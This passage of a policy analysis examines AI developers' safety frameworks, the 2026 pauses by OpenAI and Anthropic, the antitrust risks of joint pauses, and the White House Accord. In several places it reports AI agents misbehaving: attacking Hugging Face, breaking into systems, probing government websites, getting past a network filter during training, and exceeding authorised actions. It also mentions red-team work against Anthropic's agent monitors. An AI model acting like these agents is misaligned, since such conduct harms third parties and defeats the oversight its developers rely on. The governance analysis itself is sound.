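The announcement committed Anthropic to the plan in the last row of the table, but not to a pause. Under the previous policy, a lower threshold for automated research would already have required the company to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Even the external review may not be compulsory now, because it is required when a particular model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model has. The company was considering another update to the RSP to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic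 may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the RSP contains conditional commitments, which apply only in certain competitive situations. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
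- If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, although the race model described earlier suggests that close races are the most dangerous.

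The model only weakly supports Anthropic's reasoning. In the earlier example, requiring the leader alone to be somewhat more careful made disaster more likely, but requiring it to take full precautions made disaster less likely. So whether one company's pause makes the world less safe depends on how careful the winner would be. Anthropic can only guess at that, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

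Other developers also make their restraint depend on rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and the company might not adopt them if others don't. Anthropic now starts with a weaker commitment than OpenAI's and may strengthen it later, which makes Anthropic less likely to have to break its word but gives rivals less to count on.

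### Was Anthropic right to drop the pledge to pause?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In Williams and Freund's summary, he and the company argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They also argued that the ASL-3 protections had already taken a great deal of work and that some higher security standards weren't possible at all. Karnofsky also thought that sufficient regulation wasn't "looking likely", so a company that paused could not expect a law to hold back its rivals.

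Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but changed their minds. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last option. The policy had included an escape clause from the start. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

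Critics reply that few people understood the pledge that way. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is glad that Anthropic announced the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this makes future coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends to others, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

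The November announcement supports Karnofsky's point about honesty. Anthropic might well have been slower to announce that it had met the threshold if that had required it to stop work. But the critics could say that the announcement was easy to make because it had so few consequences.

The critics seem right that the change showed self-governance giving way to competition, since Anthropic itself gives competition as a main reason. It is harder to tell how much the change reduced safety. A pledge with a wide escape clause might not have produced a pause anyway, although using the clause would have brought embarrassment, one of the few penalties a voluntary policy carries.

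Competition doesn't explain everything that is missing from the new version. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability. Both would be fairly easy, and neither depends on what OpenAI does. They also wanted the company to push harder for regulation, since Anthropic believes the problem requires collective action. The draft law it published in June partly did this.

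### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced at the end of August that, after the break-ins by its own models, it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

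In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace across the industry. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast" and that developers should use the extra time for safety. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly agents could behave. Each of the three steps in his plan needs a different actor.

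1. A company can give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries can agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would get involved where necessary, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree.
3. Democratic governments can seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. Amodei expects this to be much harder, and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* mentions the difficulty of checking whether those governments comply.

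The division is sensible, but inspection is the only step a company takes alone, and slowing down, the point of the essay, begins at the second step. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, both backed the essay. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

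Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A general slowdown might help the leading company stay ahead. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the terms, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

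OpenAI paused work again soon after the essay. On 20 September, an agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. About a week later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

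Anthropic went further on 30 November, this time without a new incident. It paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, from November to January. During the delay, it is moving technical staff to safety and security work and setting up computers that protect model weights better. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei (2026) announced these measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delays "costly" and said no particular danger had prompted the six-week delay.

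The losses from these pauses are hard to judge from outside. A company that holds back a new model can still sell its existing ones, so it mostly loses future sales and some of its lead. OpenAI probably lost more from its second pause and the shelved release than from the two weeks in August, because it gave up a planned product and had no fixed date for returning to normal.

The effect on the pace of progress looks small. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at 1.9 times its old speed would still average about 1.7 times over the year. Progress won't stop entirely, because the delay affects only the early training of one model.

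Holding back releases does even less to slow research. METR found that the acceleration came largely from human researchers using AI as an assistant. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and in informal polls, employees with access to the best of them estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. That estimate may be much too high. Still, a pause in releases keeps such a model away from criminals while leaving it available to the researchers building its successor. The 14-day wait is aimed at that problem, but it is short.

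Anthropic paused nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so a company can evidently pause without having pledged to. But nobody outside the company can hold it to the January date or demand another delay if the work isn't finished by then.

### Who inside a company can adopt or block a plan?

The people within an AI developer, like those within a government, may want different things. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) divides the people inside a company into managers, workers and investors. Managers write the policies and assign the staff to carry them out. Workers can protest or leave, which matters in a field where skilled people are hard to replace. In one of the paper's examples, thousands of Google employees objected in 2018 to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided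 not to renew the contract. Investors can vote, propose resolutions or refuse to provide more money.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP, normally approve each Risk Report and the decisions that follow from it. But if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This check is useful because a company in a race is more likely to make that argument than any other excuse.

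Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of the company's board over time, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the RSP, so a board that disliked the trust's veto over Risk Reports could remove that veto from the policy. The trust's main remedy would be to choose different directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trust's consent.

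Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 people read the complete Risk Report, so it would be hard to hide a serious gap between it and the public version.

OpenAI gives more formal power to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owned only about a quarter of the company after an October 2025 restructuring, but it appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. Formal power may not be enough, though. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. A board that tried to impose a long pause might face a similar revolt, especially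 if the employees' wealth depended on the next model.

### What does a stock-market listing change?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company's value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Its executives now need to keep the confidence of a much larger group of investors, many of whom may have bought shares without reading the RSP.

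A listing also forces a company to disclose more, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Zinner describes how Anthropic rewrote one warning in its prospectus twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a major acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus was a better source for that safety information than the safety framework.

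Shareholders also have some legal influence. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people its business affects. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, shareholders can sue over that balance only if they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Since 2% of Anthropic would be worth about $26 billion, the $2 million threshold means far more investors can now bring a case. They would rarely win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Investors who think the company is too cautious have the same right to sue as those who think it is reckless.

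Employees who can sell their shares may be freer to resign over a safety dispute, but those who keep theirs lose money if a pause lowers the price.

So far, investors haven't punished Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose on news of the November pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But that is one reaction to a delay with a planned end, and investors might react very differently to a year-long pause while OpenAI sold a better model.

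## What can AI companies do together?

AI companies can together take some steps that would do too much harm to a company acting alone, or would achieve almost nothing. Slowing down is one of them, which is why Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" leaves it to developers acting as a group.

Shared tests are probably the easiest thing for AI companies to agree on. If each developer designs its own test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, nobody can compare the results. One company can publish a better test but can't make its rivals use it. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step in 2025, when they ran their safety tests on each other's models. Agreement gets harder once a bad result could stop a release, because each company then has a reason to want a lenient test.

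AI companies can share information about incidents and threats, which helps because they build similar systems and make similar mistakes. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins by Claude models. But a company that reports its failures alone helps its rivals without learning from theirs, a problem that an agreement to share reports solves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds several other options, including sharing computing power for safety work and building models together just for testing.

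A pause is the hardest of these measures to carry out. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that none could be confident the others would follow. He also quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

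### Why would a company stop only if its rival does?

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to pause for a year. The invented numbers in this table combine a company's profits with the harm it would suffer in a disaster. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8, 8 | 1, 16 |
| **A continues** | 16, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B pauses, A gets 16 by continuing and only 8 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 4 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A therefore continues whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so they get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each if both had paused.

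Trust alone doesn't solve this, because A would do better by continuing even if it were certain that B would pause. A conditional promise can solve it by making B's pause depend on A's. If B restarts as soon as A does, A can't keep benefiting from being the only one at work, so it must choose between 8 if both pause and 4 if both continue.

This works only if B notices that A has restarted. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the year. If A secretly carries on from the start and B finds out after one month, A gets one month at a yearly rate of 16 and eleven months at a yearly rate of 4. That comes to 5, so A would have done better to keep its promise. If B takes six months to find out, A gets 10 and does better by cheating. The break-even point is four months.

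Verification also protects the company that keeps to the deal. If B discovers the cheating after a month, it ends up with 3.75, slightly less than the 4 it would have had with no deal. If B discovers it after six months, it ends up with 2.5. A cautious company might refuse to sign if it expected to find out that late, even if it thought cheating was unlikely.

The real deadline for catching a cheat could be much shorter than four months. The example assumes that A's advantage disappears once B restarts, but a head start in AI may last, especially if A has used it to build a model that speeds up A's research.

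The table also leaves out other developers. If a third developer carried on and took enough customers to bring the value of a joint pause below 4 for both A and B, they would both refuse to sign, however good the verification was. Anthropic's essay accordingly describes a pause by several well-funded developers in more than one country. According to the essay, a credible pause also needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and somebody to settle disputes. Without a trigger, two companies that have each promised to stop when the other stops could both wait forever.

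Nobody has shown that developers could verify such a pause, and Felstead expects the technical problems to be difficult. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in might help, since someone with an employee's access could probably tell whether a huge training run was happening. They would find it much harder to tell whether researchers were quietly developing a better training method on a few machines.

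### Why is a joint pause risky under antitrust law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. The classic example is an agreement to limit output, such as two steelmakers promising each other to make less steel.

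A coordinated pause looks very much like the steelmakers' deal. Competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks that perhaps the most valuable kind of safety cooperation is also the most exposed to antitrust law. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se. That case does leave the developers a little room, because the Court judged the college sports association's limits on televised games under the rule of reason. It did so because a sports league can't exist without some agreements between competitors. The association still lost, and AI companies would struggle to argue that they can't sell AI without a pause.

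Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient toward AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them.

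A pause's risk depends on its design. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. The first three designs below are versions of this scheme, and Felstead discusses the fourth as a possible law.

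| Design | Antitrust risk | Chance that the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Poor, because each gains by continuing |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | High, and possibly illegal per se | Better, if they can verify it |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | In between, since one company's failed test still stops another's work | Depends on the auditor's access |
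| A law requires developers to stop | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Good at home, but the law may not reach foreign rivals |

The terms that would make companies keep an agreement are also evidence against them. In the example of A and B, the pause held because each company could check on the other and would end its own pause if it caught the other cheating. A lawyer suing them would use those terms to prove that they had an agreement and what it required.

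A company that lost such a case would owe three times the damage it had caused. It could also face class actions and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. Felstead therefore expects the law to discourage cooperation even where the companies might win. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit has already been filed over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress.

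The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 are much safer legally than an agreed pause would be, provided that each company made its own decision. Two companies that stop at the same time don't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act unless they agreed to stop. But if their executives discussed the dates beforehand, a plaintiff would certainly seek their emails as evidence of an agreement.

### What would make cooperation legally safer?

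The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, could publish guidance on safety cooperation. As a precedent, their 2014 statement on cybersecurity said that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about threats, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the statement a useful model for sharing information about threats and weaknesses. It would help much less with a pause, because it didn't cover information about output or strategic plans. In October the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, but guidance wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs.

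Companies could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells a company in advance whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026. On 5 August it withdrew a letter it had given in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote their shares. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, take the two events to show both the value and the limits of such letters. That letter stood for 39 years, but a developer planning a pause would still have to consider that the next administration might take a different view.

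Only Congress could give lasting protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to companies that do research together, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes it as partial, and an agreement to stop research fits poorly under a law meant to encourage it. Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let rivals share information about dangerous capabilities. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go much further than Amodei's waiver by letting companies agree on when to stop.

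Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that makes developers stop when their models cross certain thresholds, though he also thinks it is the least likely in the near term. Such a law wouldn't need the companies to agree, an advantage he doesn't stress. An exemption only permits a pause, so one reluctant company could still prevent it.

The government can also bring the companies together. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in October, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A meeting would help companies find out what officials are likely to object to, but an official's presence doesn't make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, even if government employees had known about it and tacitly approved.

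Current and former enforcers mostly say no antitrust exemption is needed. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argues that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't see the need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

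These comments conflict with Felstead's warning less than they seem to, because Kanter and Lehane are talking about cooperation on safety in general, while Felstead mainly worries about an agreement to stop work. Developers could therefore go ahead with shared tests and incident reports under existing law while the argument over a pause continues. That argument was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) included a debate over whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection.

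### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

The payoff table also shows why antitrust officials are suspicious of agreements between competitors. If we replace "pauses" with "charges high prices", the same numbers describe a cartel, in which each company would like to undercut the other but both earn more if neither undercuts than if both do. Verifying that companies keep to their agreement would also make a cartel last longer.

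A pause could be profitable even if nobody believed in the danger. The companies would save billions of dollars on training and could sell their existing models for longer without a rival's better model forcing prices down. Customers would pay more for older technology, and a court would have to decide whether the companies had paused because of a risk or because pausing was profitable.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is especially worried about combining an antitrust exemption with new regulation. Small companies that hadn't joined the pause would normally use it to catch up, which limits how much the big companies could gain from pausing. That limit would disappear if the big companies also obtained rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", Ferguson said, though in September he had described his suspicions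 as a personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among members of Congress.

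Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. It is strong against a broad exemption but weaker against a narrow one, because Congress could write terms that a cartel would dislike. For example, the exemption could cover only pauses triggered by an independent tester, require every agreement to be published, forbid discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a few months unless a regulator renews it. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that keep it from becoming a cover for collusion.

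Such terms would reduce the danger without removing it. The independent tester would need to know enough to recognise a false alarm, but the companies asking for the pause would hold most of the evidence.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can already pursue the less risky kinds of cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023. It had six members when Felstead described it in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its AI Safety Fund pays for independent research on reducing the risks of frontier models. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement among its members to share information.

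Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. Some secrecy makes sense, because a published list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. But because of it, outsiders can't tell how often members share anything, or whether a warning from one company has ever led another to change a model. The Forum's existence is better evidence that rivals can meet and fund research than that they can restrain each other.

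Felstead thinks an intermediary of this kind works well for general principles, joint policy statements and some exchange of information. For deep technical work or binding commitments, he prefers direct agreements between developers. He may be right that direct agreements allow deeper cooperation, but a deal between two companies would leave out the competitors whose progress makes those two afraid to slow down.

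### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The government acted as convener, and the companies promised to put four layers of control and audit in place. The National Law Review describes them as follows:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
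2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

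The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. None of them promised to slow down, alone or together, so the Accord avoided the hardest antitrust problem. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said afterwards that developers were "moving together as one", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He was talking about safety and innovation, but the phrase might also suggest the kind of coordination between competitors that antitrust law restricts.

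The Accord has no penalty for breaking it and names no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the Accord doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, how independent they must be or what they must test. The company doesn't have to publish the audit, and the board committee doesn't have to do anything in particular if the auditor finds a serious danger.

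The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points to the argument that, because the commitments are public, the FTC could act against a company that broke them. The FTC can already take action against companies that deceive their customers. But "robust" controls are hard to define, and a company with weak ones could say that it had met its own standard. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

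The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met members of the White House's AI task force. CNA quotes the White House's statement of what they agreed.

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

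Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that has done nothing, but some of the wording is still noncommittal, since each company only "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

The deadlines are in a little awkward an order. A company must hire its auditor up to a month before the standards the auditor will check are due. The board committee's first meeting is due on the same day as those standards, so the committee will probably be able to confirm that controls exist but not that they have worked. Because the White House refers to "minimum internal standards", each company may write its own minimum.

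The task force may have more to say soon afterwards. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. One of the report's three subjects is how to control models and hold someone accountable for them.

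### What does the Accord change for a company?

The Accord changes fairly little for a company that already had such controls. Anthropic had a safety framework, an officer in charge of carrying it out and embedded evaluators before the December meeting, and OpenAI had a safety committee and agreements with four outside assessors. Some of these evaluators and assessors may not count for the third layer, because they test models, whereas the Accord calls for someone who checks the company's controls. Such a company may also need to change which directors receive the reports.

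Such a company benefits more from its rivals' promises. If it was already paying for a safety team and outside reviews, it was at a small disadvantage against any competitor that wasn't, and the Accord should narrow that gap. But this benefit depends on the rivals doing the work properly, which the company can't check because no signatory has to publish its audits or share them with the others.

A company without these controls had to do much more. It had 28 days from the December meeting to form a team and find an auditor, and another month to write standards and bring in its board. That is enough time to sign a contract but hardly enough to build good monitoring. The quickest way to comply would be to give a few existing employees a new title and hire a consulting firm with little experience of frontier models. Even this would have some value, because somebody would be responsible for looking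 for problems and directors would find it harder to claim that nobody had told them. The Accord might raise the lowest standard in the industry without doing much for companies that already have good controls.

It is less clear what Nvidia has to change, since it mainly sells chips and the commitments are for companies that develop and deploy frontier models. Its signature matters more for a possible pause, because a chip supplier can see who is buying a lot of new computing power.

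A pause might need the cooperation of several companies that haven't signed the Accord. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but didn't sign, and no Chinese developer is in either group. xAI signed but wasn't among the Forum's members in 2025. Anthropic's condition for a pause was that developers in several countries stop and can check on one another, and neither the Forum nor the Accord gives them a way to do that.

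## Do companies keep the plans they adopt, and what makes them?

AI companies made safety promises to governments well before the White House Accord, and researchers have checked whether the companies kept some of them. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight commitments to President Biden's White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, paying outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what their models can and can't do.

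Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their exact wording. They then searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator those documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum. Protection of model weights was by far the weakest area. Across its three indicators, the 16 companies earned about eight of 48 possible points (17%), and 11 companies earned none.

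A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. A company may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it, and some of the 16 hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies left their models unprotected, but much better evidence that the public couldn't tell whether the models were protected.

The scores could also be too generous. The study has no baseline, so a company that was already testing its models in 2022 gets the same point as one that started because of the promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making commitments, companies publish a report on what they did about each one. They also want commitments to be more precise. "Empowering trust and safety teams", for example, could mean many different things.

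### Did companies publish the frameworks they promised?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easy to check, because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists three signatories that already had detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

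The twelve companies that Williams and Freund counted as having frameworks in March 2026 include Nvidia and the coding company Magic, which weren't among these sixteen original signatories. Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) did sign. In July 2026, more than a year after the deadline for publishing a framework, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai had not published one and advised Mistral to publish a full one.

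Companies that published plans could still promise very different things. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise the risks of particular uses instead of concentrating on catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, covers documents, so it can show that a company has no plan for outside oversight but not whether staff follow the plan they have.

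Outsiders need access to a company's systems to check whether it keeps its plan. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Reading Anthropic's framework would not have revealed them, and METR could run the test only because Anthropic agreed to it.

### Grading companies against a fixed standard

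The AI Safety Index covers more than whether companies keep their promises. Seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
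|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Of the eight companies graded both times, four got worse overall and only Meta improved. The comparison is rough because the institute added two indicators and one reviewer between the two rounds.

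According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios says in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that this suggests the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

The index has much the same weakness as the White House study. It can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that is bad at safety from one that discloses its safety work poorly. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, which helps, but those answers are also self-reported.

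The institute isn't neutral, either. It has campaigned for a pause since 2023. One of its indicators is whether a company endorses an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. Another is whether the company answers the survey. A company could keep every promise it has made and still lose marks on both. But two indicators out of 37 can't explain why six companies failed on existential safety.

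OpenAI scored 83% in the White House study and a C in the index. These results are compatible, because the study compared OpenAI with its own promises and the index compared it with what the experts think a company should do. Suppose one company promises to test for two dangers and does, while another promises to test for ten and tests for eight. The first has the better record, but the second is probably safer. A company can also improve its record by promising less.

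### Laws that turn a promise into a duty

A handful of state laws now give companies a legal reason to keep their plans, or prepare auditors to check them.

| Law | Main dates | What it adds | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
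| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Attorney general and an office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315, Illinois | Most duties from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | A yearly independent audit | An auditor hired by the developer, then the attorney general | As in New York |
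| SB 813, California | Criteria for auditors due by January 2028 | Official recognition of expert auditors | A state agency checks the auditors | Loss of recognition |
| AB 1405, California | Registry due by January 2029 | Compulsory registration of auditors | The same agency | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

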